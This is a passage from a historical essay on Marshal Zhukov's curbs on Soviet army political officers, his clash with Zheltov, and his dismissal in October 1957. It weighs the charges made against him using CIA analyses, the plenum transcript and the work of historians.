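Zhukov then narrowed the political officers' mission to supporting commanders and protecting the standing of everyone in command, down to the non-commissioned officers. He also found the political departments overstaffed and called for a major study of their structure. He argued that much of their work had become needlessly formal, and that the party and Komsomol organisations in the units could do it with more imagination.

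The CIA's analysts thought this proposal more dangerous to the political officers than it sounded. A unit's party organisation could spread propaganda and improve discipline, but it had no right to question a command decision. A political officer could question one, and he had superiors outside the commander's control. Moving work from him to the party organisation would therefore strengthen a party body but remove a check on the commander. Zhukov may have thought he had a precedent, because the party abolished the political departments in the transport ministries and the ordinary police after its congress of February 1956. The CIA did not say how many army posts he cut.

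### Crime, drink and slow tanks

Zhukov's stated reasons were discipline and readiness for war. On 12 May 1956, a month after his speech to the political officers, he issued a secret order on crime, drunkenness and insubordination in the forces. The order is better evidence of his motives than his public speeches because he had no audience to impress and was admitting failings in an army he ran. The political officers were an obvious target for his anger, since morale and discipline were among their chief responsibilities.

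Zhukov was still complaining about indiscipline ten months later. The CIA's *Zhukov Address to GSFG Senior Troop Commanders* (1957), an informant's summary of a speech to senior commanders in East Germany, records his displeasure at many acts of hooliganism by Soviet soldiers and violations of East German sovereignty. He told the commanders that they were letting down their minister just as he had signed an agreement on the presence of Soviet troops in the country. His order protecting commanders had probably been in force for about two years by then, but it had not ended the indiscipline, at least in Germany.

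The same speech shows why he begrudged time in the classroom. He wanted operational plans that would bring Soviet forces to the English Channel on the second day of a war, and he had just watched tank exercises that he found too slow. When Marshal Andrei Grechko, who commanded the troops in Germany, said the exercises were meant as a demonstration, Zhukov replied that nobody needed demonstrations and that tanks had to force their way ahead. He also told the commanders about new aircraft, tanks and rockets. In the CIA's interpretation, he thought political officers did nothing to help troops master these weapons and often got in the way of commanders trying to meet their training targets.

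Commanders no longer had to answer to their subordinates at party meetings, but they had more to fear from Zhukov. According to Kletskov, when a unit had a serious accident or failing, Zhukov removed its commander from his post, reduced his rank and discharged him to the reserve, a standard punishment known as the *troichatka*, or "threefold". In March or April 1957 Zhukov probably also issued Order No. 060, a disciplinary decree that soldiers considered too severe, according to reports that reached the CIA.

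### Military Councils and letters to the Central Committee

At the October plenum of 1957, Zhukov's accusers also said that he had wanted to abolish the Higher Military Council, on which members of the Presidium sat with the senior commanders, and to reduce the Military Councils of the districts and fleets to advisory bodies. Members of a council could appeal to authorities above the district commander, but if the council only advised him, he could ignore their objections.

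The evidence for these plans for the councils comes from men who were justifying Zhukov's dismissal. Kletskov repeats the general charge that Zhukov undermined the councils, without citing an order or describing a case. The plans would fit Zhukov's dislike of divided authority. They would also have been more serious than shortening political lectures, because party doctrine treated the councils as the collective counterpart to one-man command, and Kletskov insists that Lenin never intended one-man command to replace them. Commanders already dominated their councils, since they presided over them and signed their orders, so Zhukov's accusers could easily have presented ordinary high-handedness as a plan.

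They also claimed that he had cut off appeals to the party leaders, although the 1952 rules obliged members to report failings. According to Kletskov, Zhukov tried to create conditions in which communists and political officers in the army were practically forbidden to approach the Central Committee on any question. Khrushchev made a similar charge to party members of the Moscow Military District on 24 and 25 October 1957. Within days the Moscow correspondent of the *Daily Worker*, the British communist newspaper, reported that political officers in particular had lost their access. William Jorden of *The New York Times* also heard that Zhukov had blocked appeals.

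These reports all date from the weeks when the party was building its case against Zhukov. The CIA's analysts checked them against the membership of the Central Committee. Zhukov could not have kept out marshals such as Rodion Malinovsky, who were members. But the congress of 1956 had elected no political officers to the Central Committee, so they could not speak there as members. They could still send complaints up through the Main Political Directorate. Nobody produced a written ban, and Kletskov's word "practically" suggests pressure from above, which could deter an officer who expected his minister to punish him for writing to the Central Committee.

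### One complaint, in 1954 and in early 1957

An imaginary case illustrates the combined effect of the changes. A colonel commanding a tank regiment keeps his crews on night driving exercises during hours set aside for political study. The crews are exhausted and accidents are increasing. His political officer, a major, thinks the training is dangerous and badly planned.

In 1954, a major serving as a regiment's political officer could not veto exercises ordered by the colonel in command. If he objected, he would speak to the colonel first, and if the colonel refused to listen, the exercises continued. The major could then encourage party members to raise the matter at their next meeting, which the colonel attended as an ordinary member. They could not cancel his order, but they could criticise any accidents, the planning and his attitude to political work. The major could also write to the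 division's political department, which could pass the complaint up through the army and the military district to the Main Political Directorate, and then to the party's Secretariat. The head of the district's political directorate could raise it in the Military Council and appeal if the district commander overruled him. Any party member in the regiment could also write directly to the Central Committee. The colonel knew all this, and knew that the major's opinion would count when he came up for promotion, so the colonel had good reason to compromise when they first spoke.

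By early 1957 that conversation has changed. The colonel is responsible for the major's own military training, and he can say that the minister wants more exercises and expects political officers to support their commanders. At the party meeting he can cite the ban, since training is plainly a service duty. The members may follow Komarov's advice and criticise the party bureau for the accidents while the colonel listens, but they cannot make him change anything. If Zhukov's accusers were right, the Military Council is losing its influence and a letter to the Central Committee may end its author's career.

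The complaint can still go up through the political departments. Zhukov had told them to back commanders but had not cut their link with Moscow. If each level passes the major's report on, it reaches Zheltov, who can take it to the party leaders without asking the minister. The security service also has informers in the regiment, but they mainly look for disloyalty and may have no interest in a badly planned exercise. Because the other routes were blocked or doubtful, much more depended on the political officers' own chain of command and on Zheltov, who headed it.

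### The Instructions of 27 April 1957

Zhukov had imposed his ban by ministerial order, but the party rules still gave every member the right to criticise. On 27 April 1957 the Central Committee tried to resolve the conflict by issuing new Instructions for party organisations in the army and navy. CIA analysts thought Zhukov had probably asked for a written ruling, and that Khrushchev may have approved one to settle relations between the minister and the Main Political Directorate.

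The Instructions required party organisations to rally the forces around the party and the government. They also banned criticism of commanders' "orders and commands" at party meetings as incompatible with one-man command. At the time this looked like a victory for Zhukov. The Central Committee had now endorsed the principle that some of a commander's actions were not open to discussion, and the CIA found no sign that spring that the ministry or the party read the text differently.

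The wording was still narrower than Zhukov's. "Service duties" covers everything a commander does in his post, but "orders and commands" can mean only the instructions he issues. Members of the imaginary tank regiment then could not criticize the order for a night exercise, but they could criticize the accidents, exhausted crews and missed political lessons that resulted. Since almost everything in a regiment results from somebody's order, under the narrow reading party meetings could again criticize most of what Zhukov had barred them from criticizing.

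The press began moving towards that reading shortly after the June plenum. Newspapers stressed that all communists had equal rights and responsibilities, whatever their rank, and the military press urged commanders to invite criticism of their professional failings. On 12 September 1957 *Red Star* carried an article by General Shmelov, the head of the Far Eastern Military District's political directorate, about an officer called Silantev who had summoned subordinates out of a party meeting without particular need. The party members had sharply criticised Silantev, and Shmelov approved. In the days before Zhukov's removal, party newspapers and journals stated outright that the protection covered only a commander's formal orders, written or spoken.

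After Zhukov's fall, party speakers claimed that the Central Committee had issued the Instructions to repair the damage he had done. The CIA doubted this, because nobody had said so in the spring. The text is also consistent with a middle view, that the Central Committee gave Zhukov the principle he wanted but in wording it could later interpret against him. It is unknown whether anyone chose the wording for that purpose.

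### The quarrel with Zheltov

Zheltov, the head of the Main Political Directorate, was nominally Zhukov's subordinate. He had made his career as a commissar and party official and, according to the CIA, had no field experience. The two men were still cooperating in March 1956, when they signed a detailed directive on how to teach the troops the lessons of the Twentieth Congress. But in April Zhukov attacked the Directorate's work in front of its own officers. In March 1957 he publicly rebuked Zheltov again, before a military audience, for taking too long to call a conference of outstanding servicemen.

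Relations between Zhukov and Zheltov broke down in the summer of 1957, after Zhukov became a full member of the Presidium. An American correspondent in Moscow heard that the two men had clashed in August over how to explain the June plenum to the troops. Zhukov accused Zheltov of insubordination. Zheltov complained to Khrushchev, who asked Suslov to look into it, and Zhukov told Suslov to keep out of defence affairs. The correspondent also heard of a meeting between the Presidium and the high command at which Zhukov tartly reminded Khrushchev that he knew how to run the armed forces.

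Another Western correspondent heard a different version, in which Zhukov objected to reading the party's letter about the anti-party group to Soviet troops abroad because he thought it would harm morale and discipline. A senior subordinate had it read anyway, and Zhukov dismissed the man, who then complained to the Central Committee. The CIA presumed this subordinate was Zheltov. If so, the story is wrong about the dismissal, because Zheltov kept his post until after Zhukov lost his.

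Both accounts are hearsay, but they agree that the dispute concerned what soldiers should hear about the June crisis, and that Suslov became involved. Khrushchev's accusations in October partly support them. He said that Zhukov had tried to have Zheltov removed and had schemed to prevent his election as a candidate member of the Central Committee. Zheltov had appealed to the leaders over Zhukov's head, which the Directorate's double position allowed, but Zhukov saw this as insubordination by an officer of his own ministry. The quarrel was unsettled when Zhukov left for Yugoslavia on 4 October, reportedly after promising Zheltov that he would fire him.

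### Did Zhukov accept the party's supremacy?

The CIA's analysts concluded that Zhukov had never challenged the party's authority over the armed forces and had objected only to how it exercised control. Much of his conduct supports this conclusion. He pressed for better political lectures, organised the study of party congresses and wanted unit party organisations to do more. If the analysts were right about the origin of the April Instructions, he also asked the Central Committee to confirm his policy, which he would have been unlikely to do if he rejected its authority.

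Zhukov's main principle, one-man command, was not new, and a Soviet general could argue for it without departing from party doctrine. According to *The Fall of Zhukov*, a 1957 article in the American magazine *The New Leader*, the reform of 1940 had required "a strict and firm single leadership" and placed political workers under the commanders. Marshal Vasilevsky had stressed the authority of commanders at the congress of 1952, while Stalin was alive and Zhukov was still in the Urals.

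Isaac Deutscher, the biographer of Stalin and Trotsky, saw the conflict in more political terms. *Did Zhukov Carry De-Stalinisation Too Far?* (Deutscher, 1957), written within weeks of the dismissal, described strong opposition among officers to any return to Stalinist methods of party control. Zhukov's attack on thinking by quotation fits this view. He and perhaps many other officers saw cutting back the political departments as part of undoing Stalin's rule, as well as a way to gain training time. Deutscher's account does not refute the CIA's, because an officer could reject Stalin's methods and still accept that the party should govern.

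The CIA's definition of mechanics is a problem, because its evidence of Zhukov's loyalty mostly concerns indoctrination, the work of explaining party policy to soldiers. Its analysts admitted that none of these examples dealt with the relationship between commanders and political officers, which they thought had decided his fate. Zhukov wanted the indoctrination lectures improved, but most of his restrictions fell on the ways the party learned about commanders: criticism at meetings, political officers' reports and letters to the Central Committee.

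If Zhukov had completed his changes, the party would have kept other means of control, since the Presidium could still dismiss a minister and the security service still had its informers. But the leaders would have depended much more on him and the security service for information about the army. CIA analysts recognised that his plans for the political officers would ultimately have placed the Main Political Directorate under the ministry alone. Their account of his intentions is probably right, since no order or speech from these years shows him denying the party's right to rule. The dispute was still more than technical, because the political officers gave the leaders information about commanders that was independent of both the minister and the security service. By October, Zhukov was reportedly threatening to dismiss the man in charge of them.

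## How Zhukov was removed in October 1957

Zhukov left Moscow for Yugoslavia on 4 October 1957, returning a June visit by its defence minister, Ivan Gošnjak. Over the next three weeks his colleagues arranged his dismissal without telling him. They settled it in the Presidium and with the senior officers before calling the Central Committee. Much of the evidence comes from the Central Committee's own archive, which historians could not use until the mid-1990s. *Georgiĭ Zhukov* (2001), a Russian volume, prints the transcript of the October plenum with related documents. The transcript shows what Khrushchev wanted the Central Committee to hear, but it is a weaker guide to what the Presidium members had said among themselves.

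### Three weeks abroad

On his way south Zhukov stopped at Yalta, where Khrushchev was on holiday. The CIA's 1959 study suggested that he might have given Khrushchev his side of the quarrel with Zheltov there, but found no sign that anything said at Yalta turned Khrushchev against him. On 7 October, back in Moscow, Khrushchev gave an interview to James Reston of *The New York Times* and complained, unprompted, that the United States had turned down a visit by Zhukov. Either Khrushchev had not yet decided to dismiss Zhukov or he was hiding the decision.

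Zhukov told the plenum that before leaving he had said goodbye to most of the Presidium, and that they had talked like the closest of friends. He said nobody had given him "the slightest hint" that his behaviour was improper. He had reason to present himself as the injured party, but he was speaking to the people who had seen him off. He must have known that Zheltov was complaining about him, but apparently not that the leaders were about to take Zheltov's side.

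On 12 October TASS, the Soviet news agency, announced that Zhukov would go on from Yugoslavia to Albania. He left Belgrade for Albania on 17 October and spent more time there than he had in Yugoslavia. CIA analysts had two possible explanations for the longer trip. Moscow was then accusing Turkey of preparing to attack Syria, and the leaders may have told Zhukov to stay away because they did not want to announce a change of defence minister during a crisis. Alternatively, Zhukov may have extended the trip himself and refused to come home until the Presidium had settled his dispute with Zheltov.

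The plenum record counts against the second explanation, since Zhukov seems not to have known that the Presidium was deciding anything. It also weakens the first, because Zhukov said in his speech that the leadership had told him before he left to visit both Yugoslavia and Albania. If so, TASS merely announced the Albanian visit late. Khrushchev took advantage of Zhukov's absence but may not have had to prolong it.

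### Zheltov's report and the letter of 19 October

On 16 October Western observers noticed more traffic than usual around the Kremlin, and rumours spread in Moscow that the Central Committee was in session. The archive lists no plenum between June and the end of October, so the meetings were smaller gatherings of senior officials. The same day *Red Star*, the army's newspaper, carried an editorial on the party's role in guiding and supervising the armed forces.

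The Presidium met on 19 October and heard a report from Zheltov. Zhukov was in Albania, so nobody was there to contradict the report. Zheltov evidently blamed Zhukov for keeping him off the Central Committee in 1956.

By the end of that day a letter had gone out in the Central Committee's name, criticising the leadership of the Ministry of Defence for inadequate political training in the forces. The Central Committee had not met. The Presidium or the Secretariat drafted and approved such documents and issued them in the Central Committee's name. Because the letter did not mention Zhukov, the CIA's analysts concluded that the leaders had not yet decided his future. The analysts thought the decision came on 22 October or just before.

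Archival evidence suggests that the manoeuvring against Zhukov began well before Zheltov's report, which set off the last stage of the removal, and that senior commanders were already involved. There is also a simpler reason for leaving Zhukov's name out of the letter. Hardly anyone in the party would have disputed that political training in the army was poor, and Zhukov had said so himself for two years. Officers could therefore endorse the complaint before anyone asked them to condemn him. A letter without his name was also less likely to alarm him if he heard about it in Albania. Whether Khrushchev reasoned this way is a guess, but the letter would have had these effects anyway.

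No known document gives the date Khrushchev decided to remove Zhukov, but it cannot have been later than 25 October. On that day the minister of culture, Nikolai Mikhailov, sent the Presidium a letter accusing Zhukov of interfering in the making of a film about Stalingrad. Mikhailov wrote it on Khrushchev's instructions after the decision, while the leaders were still gathering evidence against Zhukov.

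### The officers hear before the minister

On the nights of 22, 23 and 24 October, Western military attachés saw large numbers of senior officers entering and leaving the Kremlin. The attachés could not know what the officers were discussing. But by the following week Khrushchev had the agreement of the army's leading commanders, and the most likely time he secured it was during those nights.

On 24 and 25 October, Khrushchev spoke to party members of the Moscow Military District and attacked Zhukov by name. He accused Zhukov of cutting his subordinates off from the Central Committee, overemphasizing one-man command, asking for Zheltov's dismissal and failing to report on his own activities. These officers heard the accusations at least a day before Zhukov did. Their district included the Kantemirov and Taman divisions, which had moved into the capital during Beria's arrest. Khrushchev may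 have chosen this audience only because it was close at hand, but when Zhukov's plane landed, party members in the troops nearest the Kremlin already knew that the First Secretary had turned against him.

On 23 October, in the same week, a Georgian newspaper and Tbilisi radio reported that Marshal Konstantin Rokossovsky, one of Zhukov's deputies, would take command of the Transcaucasus Military District, on the Turkish border. Rokossovsky stayed in Moscow, spoke against Zhukov at the plenum, and did not appear in Tbilisi until 6 November. The CIA's analysts reasonably concluded that his posting was meant to put pressure on Turkey and had little to do with Zhukov. The announcement misled some observers, and *Zhukov News Released* (1957), a report in the New Zealand daily *The Press*, listed him with the changes in the high command and wrongly described him as already removed from Moscow.

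### The dismissal on 26 October

The Presidium summoned Zhukov from Albania at short notice. He landed in Moscow on 26 October and went straight from the airport to the Kremlin, where the Presidium was waiting. The members told him he was no longer defence minister. He argued, at least over details, and insisted that he had no part in producing the Stalingrad film. The CIA understood that the session was stormy. The only outward sign was that the leaders were late for a reception at the Iranian embassy. They had put back their arrival from six o'clock to seven and came at eight.

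TASS announced that evening that Marshal Rodion Malinovsky had replaced Zhukov as minister of defence. According to *Marshal of Victory* (2017), an article on the Kazakh history website e-history.kz, officials had drafted the decree in advance. The website is a minor source, but the claim fits the date of Mikhailov's letter. At the Iranian reception Khrushchev told a Western correspondent a fable about Pinya, a humble little Jew who proved braver in a moment of danger than a burly anarchist. CIA analysts suspected that Pinya stood for Khrushchev and the anarchist for Zhukov.

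Malinovsky was an obvious choice. He was a marshal with a strong war record, a member of the Central Committee and one of Zhukov's first deputies, so he could take over the ministry the same day. Khrushchev had known him since the Stalingrad campaign, and the CIA considered him a strong supporter of the First Secretary. *RUSSIA*, an article in the American news magazine Time, reports that Malinovsky was quick to call his old chief a "fresh-baked Bonaparte". It repeats a story that he had never forgiven Zhukov for taking over his lagging offensive in Romania in 1944, but gives his desire for the post as the more likely motive. Neither motive is proven, and at the plenum Malinovsky said that he and Zhukov had always got on well.

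In June, Zhukov had told the Presidium that tanks could move only on his order. The leaders named Malinovsky minister in the same announcement that removed Zhukov, so the army was never without a minister and no general could honestly have been unsure whose orders counted. Because Malinovsky was a professional soldier, the change was also harder to present as a civilian takeover of the ministry.

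Khrushchev avoided the mistakes his opponents had made four months earlier. They had attacked him in person while his friends could still send for help, had approached Zhukov only that day, and had then been forced to accept a plenum. Khrushchev attacked Zhukov while Zhukov was abroad, had the commanders on his side before Zhukov returned, and called the plenum himself, knowing he would win. The Presidium gave him little trouble. As the CIA's analysts pointed out, the June crisis had discredited Bulganin, Voroshilov was too weak to resist, and most of the other members owed their seats to Khrushchev.

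Foreigners in Moscow were at first unsure what the news meant, since TASS had given no reason for the change and mentioned no new post for Zhukov. Some thought he might become a minister without portfolio or receive an honorary position. By 27 October, most Westerners there took the announcement as a sign that Khrushchev was confident of being in charge, according to the Associated Press' *Zhukov Removal Interpreted as Downfall Rather Than Promotion* (1957). Deutscher thought the way Zhukov was dismissed was meant to humiliate him. In an article for an issue dated 14 November, he was still unsure whether Zhukov's followers among the officers would fight back.

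### The plenum of 28 and 29 October

Zhukov still sat on the Presidium and the Central Committee, so the leaders needed a plenum to expel him. The Central Committee met on 28 October, two days after the dismissal, and finished on the evening of the 29th. In 1959 CIA analysts, who did not have the records, guessed that the meeting had lasted until the 30th or 31st.

The leaders had settled the outcome before the plenum met. The files contain a draft of its resolution, "On Improving Party-Political Work in the Soviet Army and Navy", which states that the Central Committee had adopted it unanimously. Party officials often prepared such drafts several days before a plenum. For this plenum, they also gave the members a set of documents, including Zhukov's secret order of May 1956 on crime and drunkenness in the forces. Marshal Vasily Sokolovsky, the chief of the General Staff, had signed that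 order with Zhukov but spoke against him at the plenum.

According to e-history.kz, 262 members of the Central Committee and the party's auditing commission attended the plenum, along with about sixty senior officers. If so, the officers present far outnumbered the few marshals and admirals on the Central Committee. The CIA had a report that the officers voted separately on Zhukov's removal and unanimously supported it.

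Suslov opened with a report that had the same title as the resolution. He accused Zhukov of weakening the councils through which party officials took part in military decisions, building a cult of his own personality, and trying to put his own men in charge of the KGB and the interior ministry. He cited Mikhailov's letter of three days earlier to support the personality cult charge. The general accusation was that Zhukov had tried to take the army away from the party.

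Khrushchev spoke last, on the evening of 29 October. He spent part of his speech on Zhukov's war record, which had no obvious bearing on the control of the army. He said he did not want to belittle Zhukov's achievements, but that Zhukov had failed at times, like every other general, and that the chief hero of Stalingrad was Vasily Chuikov, the commander who had held the city. Zhukov's reputation might have made members hesitate to expel him, so Khrushchev had good reason to diminish it before they voted. The attack continued in public. The Press' *Admission of Mistakes* (1957) relayed a charge that Zhukov had failed to eliminate the enemy's forces after the victory at Stalingrad.

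Editors revised the transcript, as they did after most plenums. They softened a remark by Khrushchev that Zhukov understood little about modern weapons. They also cut a passage in which he said that no single official, not even the First Secretary, could take over all the functions of the Central Committee. An editorial memorandum on the final text is dated 18 March 1958, nine days before Khrushchev became premier as well as First Secretary.

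### Zhukov's two speeches

Zhukov spoke twice and occasionally interrupted other speakers. His first speech, after Suslov had set out the case against him, was a long defence of his record. He rejected the more lurid accusations and made clear that he disagreed with the grounds for his dismissal. He said he did not believe the members had gathered to examine individual offences, because the question was ultimately "political, not juridical".

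This can be taken as a protest. Zhukov wanted the Central Committee to know he understood that if the leaders had already decided, he could refute every charge and still lose. But the remark was also a concession, because he did not dispute the party's right to remove a minister it no longer trusted, without proving an offence as a court would have to. He seems to have decided beforehand to accept responsibility for some mistakes. He said any working official might make them, denied that he had departed from the party's line, and promised to remain a reliable member. Molotov had resisted more stubbornly in July 1955, when a plenum attacked him over Yugoslavia.

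Zhukov's second speech, given shortly before Khrushchev's, was much briefer and more contrite. In the statement published in *Pravda*, the party's newspaper, he called the plenum an important lesson. Some speakers had reminded him that he had already lost his place on the Central Committee in 1946 and had learned nothing from it. He replied that he could not accept that removal or the charges as correct at the time, but that now it was another matter. He admitted his mistakes and promised to correct them. This was very useful to Khrushchev because a famous victim of Stalin was telling the country that his removal, unlike the one in 1946, was just.

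The newspapers did not print Zhukov's defence, so for almost forty years outsiders knew that he had admitted his mistakes but not whether he had first argued against the charges.

### The marshals and the vote

No officer spoke in Zhukov's defence. *Pravda* named eleven who spoke against him, including seven marshals, and added "and others". Malinovsky began by saying that he bore Zhukov no ill will, then criticised him severely. He said it was regrettable that things in the army had gone so far that the Central Committee had to step in. Admiral Sergei Gorshkov, who had become head of the navy under Zhukov in 1956, said that Zhukov thought himself infallible and met disagreement with rage and abuse.

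On the first day a speaker mentioned Marshal Konev's "special friendship" with Zhukov. Anxious to protect himself, Konev went to Khrushchev and sent the Presidium a note, insisting that he and Zhukov had never been especially close. Khrushchev began his own speech by clearing Konev and praising him as a loyal member of the party. Everybody in the hall could see from this that friendship with Zhukov had become dangerous, and that a man who renounced it in time would be safe. Marshal Semyon Budyonny, the old cavalry commander, also disowned his past ties with Zhukov.

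Several officers made a point of saying that Khrushchev was chairman of the Defence Council as well as First Secretary. The council was the supreme command body, though the government had not yet publicly admitted that it existed, and its chairman was in effect commander-in-chief. The officers were thus acknowledging that Khrushchev could give orders to the armed forces directly as well as through the defence minister.

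The plenum voted unanimously to remove Zhukov from the Presidium and the Central Committee, and instructed the Secretariat to find him other work. On the plenum's second day, Khrushchev said that Zhukov would get a post suited to his experience. Khrushchev and Mikoyan also made a surprise appearance that day, smiling, at a reception in the Turkish embassy.

### How the news came out

The party told its own members first. Marshal Biryuzov, the head of air defence, denounced Zhukov at a meeting of leading Moscow communists on 31 October, and Rokossovsky spoke at another in the Moscow region the next day. Similar meetings followed in all the military districts, and the CIA found no evidence that any major commander protested.

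Meanwhile the Central Committee sent a closed letter about the affair to party organisations throughout the country. The CIA's *CC/CPSU Letter Concerning Removal of Zhukov as Minister of Defense* (1957), which corrects an earlier report from a Soviet informant, dates the letter to 31 October and describes its contents as much the same as the Soviet press coverage. The agency's 1959 study still used the uncorrected date, 1 November, to argue that the plenum had lasted longer than it did.

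Moscow Radio broadcast the resolution on 2 November, and *Pravda* printed it the next day with a summary of the speeches. The broadcast dated the plenum only to late October. *The Press* reported that nobody had seen Zhukov in Moscow since his return on 26 October and that he was presumably at home, but he had spent part of that week appearing before the Central Committee.

A week passed between Zhukov's dismissal and the announcement of his expulsion, and the archival dates explain most of the delay. The plenum opened two days after the dismissal and sat for two days, and the leaders then needed four days to inform the party and prepare the published text. Analysts at the time wondered about the delay. The CIA considered whether Khrushchev had been trying to persuade Zhukov to take a lesser post, or whether rivals had forced the dismissal on Khrushchev and he had spent the week resisting.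 Khrushchev may still have offered Zhukov a job that week, but the delay is not evidence that he did.

### Zhukov and Beria

With Zhukov in October 1957, as with Beria in July 1953, the leaders first removed a colleague and then called a plenum to present his removal as a matter of principle. Speakers at both meetings blamed the removed man for policies or habits that others had shared, and editors revised the record afterwards. But Zhukov was allowed to attend his plenum, answer his accusers and go home. Beria was held in a military prison while the Central Committee condemned him, and an officer shot him five months later.

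Part of the difference is that the leaders stopped killing defeated rivals after 1953. Malenkov still had a ministry after he lost the premiership in 1955, and even the members of the anti-party group received minor jobs far from Moscow. Zhukov was also promised other work, but the Secretariat never found him any, and the leadership retired him in early 1958.

The leaders had used armed officers and tanks against Beria's guards, but they had no force stronger than the army to use against Zhukov, who commanded it. They made sure that the army would not act for him by talking to its commanders while he was away, so they did not need to arrest him when he reached the Kremlin on 26 October.

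## The charges against Zhukov and the evidence for them

In the resolution that *Pravda* printed on 3 November 1957, the Central Committee accused Zhukov of trying to end the party's control of the armed forces, promoting a cult of his own personality, and being disposed to "adventurism" in foreign policy and in running his ministry. Suslov and Khrushchev had gone much further at the closed plenum, where they said that he wanted soldiers in charge of the security service and the police, had set up a secret school for saboteurs, kept military intelligence to himself, and held views on disarmament that came close to treason.

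Mark Kramer, a Harvard historian who read the plenum files soon after they opened, examined most of these accusations in the bulletin of the Cold War International History Project and found them largely contrived. That description fits several of them, but the evidence varies considerably between charges, and much of it comes from the accusers.

### A cult of personality

According to the resolution, Zhukov had lost his "party modesty" and belittled what the Soviet people, their soldiers and commanders, and the party had done to win the war. Suslov told the plenum that Zhukov had pursued his own prestige without regard for the party's interests. The party had only just fought the abuses of Stalin's cult, he said, and must never let anyone build another. Most of his listeners knew Khrushchev's speech of February 1956 and would have taken this as more than a complaint about vanity, because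 Stalin's cult had put one man beyond criticism and many of their colleagues had died as a result.

Suslov's main exhibit was *The Great Battle*, a documentary about Stalingrad. The authorities had commissioned it in October 1953 to replace a 1943 film that they thought gave Stalin too much prominence. The new film was finished in early 1957 and then revised. Suslov said that Zhukov had intervened in it many times to magnify his own part. Zhukov had already denied this to the Presidium on 26 October, and Suslov told the plenum that the denial was false. He relied on the letter from the minister of culture, which is poor evidence because Khrushchev had requested it after deciding to dismiss Zhukov. Zhukov may well have interfered, though, since he had helped to plan the battle and was known to be proud of it.

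Suslov also cited an article on the war for the *Great Soviet Encyclopedia* and a majestic painting of Zhukov in the Soviet Army Museum. At the Moscow Military District's meeting on 24 October, and again in an article by Konev in *Pravda*, Zhukov was accused of wanting to display a portrait of himself liberating Berlin on a white horse. Konev had a personal interest in the matter, because his army group had also fought its way into Berlin and a portrait of Zhukov as the city's liberator left him out.

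Zhukov's Leningrad speeches are better evidence of his vanity. The CIA also heard that he had retired a colonel of the General Staff for being overweight and missing physical training, and that Khrushchev later reinstated the man. Such stories suggest that Zhukov was an overbearing minister, but they do not show that he was building a following for political use. Kramer points out that self-promotion was common in Soviet politics, and that official praise of Khrushchev in the late 1950s far exceeded anything Zhukov may have encouraged for himself.

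*Pravda* added that Zhukov had repeated his mistakes of 1946. The leadership had spent twenty months repudiating Stalin's methods, but it was now citing Stalin's case against him as a precedent.

Khrushchev attacked Zhukov's competence as well as his vanity. He said that the other generals knew at least as much about military science, perhaps much more, and that Zhukov had a poor understanding of the latest technology. *The Purge of Marshal Zhukov* (1963), an article in an American journal of Slavic studies, lists the misdirection of military science and organisation as a separate official charge. Kramer thinks that Khrushchev raised the subject because the other allegations were so flimsy. Kramer credits Zhukov with improving morale and the readiness of front-line units, and notes that in Hungary, the only large operation while Zhukov was minister, Soviet troops achieved their aims within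 days against armed resistance. Defeating insurgents doesn't show that a minister understands rockets, but it hardly suggests that his army was in decline.

### Soldiers over the KGB and the Interior Ministry

Suslov told the plenum that Zhukov had recently proposed replacing the chairman of the KGB and the minister of internal affairs with military officers. He asked whether Zhukov was trying to fill both posts with people who would owe their positions to him. Khrushchev said that Zhukov wanted to put the KGB, the Interior Ministry and everything else under the Ministry of Defence. He added that in another month or so Zhukov would have demanded authority over the Central Committee too.

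This would have been grave if true, because with one minister commanding the army, the security service and the police, his colleagues would have had no armed force to use against him, as they had used the army against Beria.

But Suslov described a general running the KGB, who would still have answered to the party leaders, whereas Khrushchev described a KGB inside the Defence Ministry, answering to Zhukov. Kramer found that Khrushchev offered no concrete evidence for his version. Suslov's is easier to believe, because Zhukov had agreed with the opposition in June that Ivan Serov, the KGB chairman, should go, and may well have suggested a soldier to succeed him.

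Kramer compares the charge that Zhukov tried to take over the KGB with the agency's own history, a top-secret textbook compiled in 1977. The textbook mentions no such attempt. It says that in the mid and late 1950s the Central Committee and the government themselves wanted experienced party and military men in the KGB to clear out Beria's influence. Kramer concludes that the accusation was disingenuous or at least highly misleading.

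The textbook does not mention Zhukov, but this barely weakens Suslov's case, because its compilers might have left out a suggestion that was never adopted. Its description of the appointments policy weakens the case more. The party already had a policy of bringing officers into the security service, so a proposal to appoint one more, even as chairman, was weak evidence of a plan to seize control of it.

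### The sabotage school and military intelligence

Suslov also said that Zhukov had decided to set up a school for saboteurs, with more than two thousand students, without telling the Central Committee. Only three people were supposed to know about it: Zhukov, General Sergei Shtemenko, who headed military intelligence, and General Khadzhi-Umar Mamsurov, whom Zhukov had picked to run the school. Mamsurov, who had fought behind the lines in the Spanish Civil War, reported the plan to the party. Khrushchev asked why Zhukov needed such men and why he kept them secret. He reminded the plenum that Beria had also gathered a group of killers in Moscow before his arrest.

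A related charge was that Shtemenko's directorate now reported only to Zhukov. The party leaders needed its reports to judge how strong foreign armies were and how likely a war was. If only Zhukov saw them, the leaders would have to rely on his account of the danger when deciding how much to spend on the army or whether to risk a confrontation.

Zhukov did not deny planning the school. The army had been training companies for sabotage behind enemy lines since 1950, under the same intelligence directorate. He argued, in substance, that a single school would train such men better than scattered companies could, and admitted that he had been wrong to go ahead without formal approval.

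His explanation is plausible. In a war with NATO, Soviet commanders would have wanted small teams to attack nuclear weapons and headquarters in the enemy's rear, and armies keep such units secret. Nobody produced evidence that Zhukov meant to use the men inside the Soviet Union. But military secrecy did not require him to hide the school from the Presidium, since he was a member himself. Two thousand men trained in sabotage, known only to the minister and two generals, would have worried any government, and his colleagues remembered that a few dozen officers had been enough to take over the Kremlin guard posts in 1953.

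The charge about the school is the hardest to dismiss. Kramer does not address it in his discussion of the accusations, so his general verdict cannot settle whether it is true. The charge about military intelligence is weaker because it seems to rest on the word of Zhukov's accusers. If both charges are true, they suggest that Zhukov habitually treated his ministry's secret work as his own business.

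That secrecy also had limits. Zhukov could keep the school out of the ministry's official reports to the leadership, but General Mamsurov, who was to run it, went to the party. He did so even though he owed his appointment to Zhukov and was one of the few people who knew about the school.

### "Adventurism" and Open Skies

The charge of "adventurism" against Zhukov seems to have referred mainly to his willingness to let foreigners inspect Soviet territory. The word normally suggests recklessness, but the CIA's analysts thought that Soviet leaders used it more broadly, for any political or military policy that might leave the country exposed.

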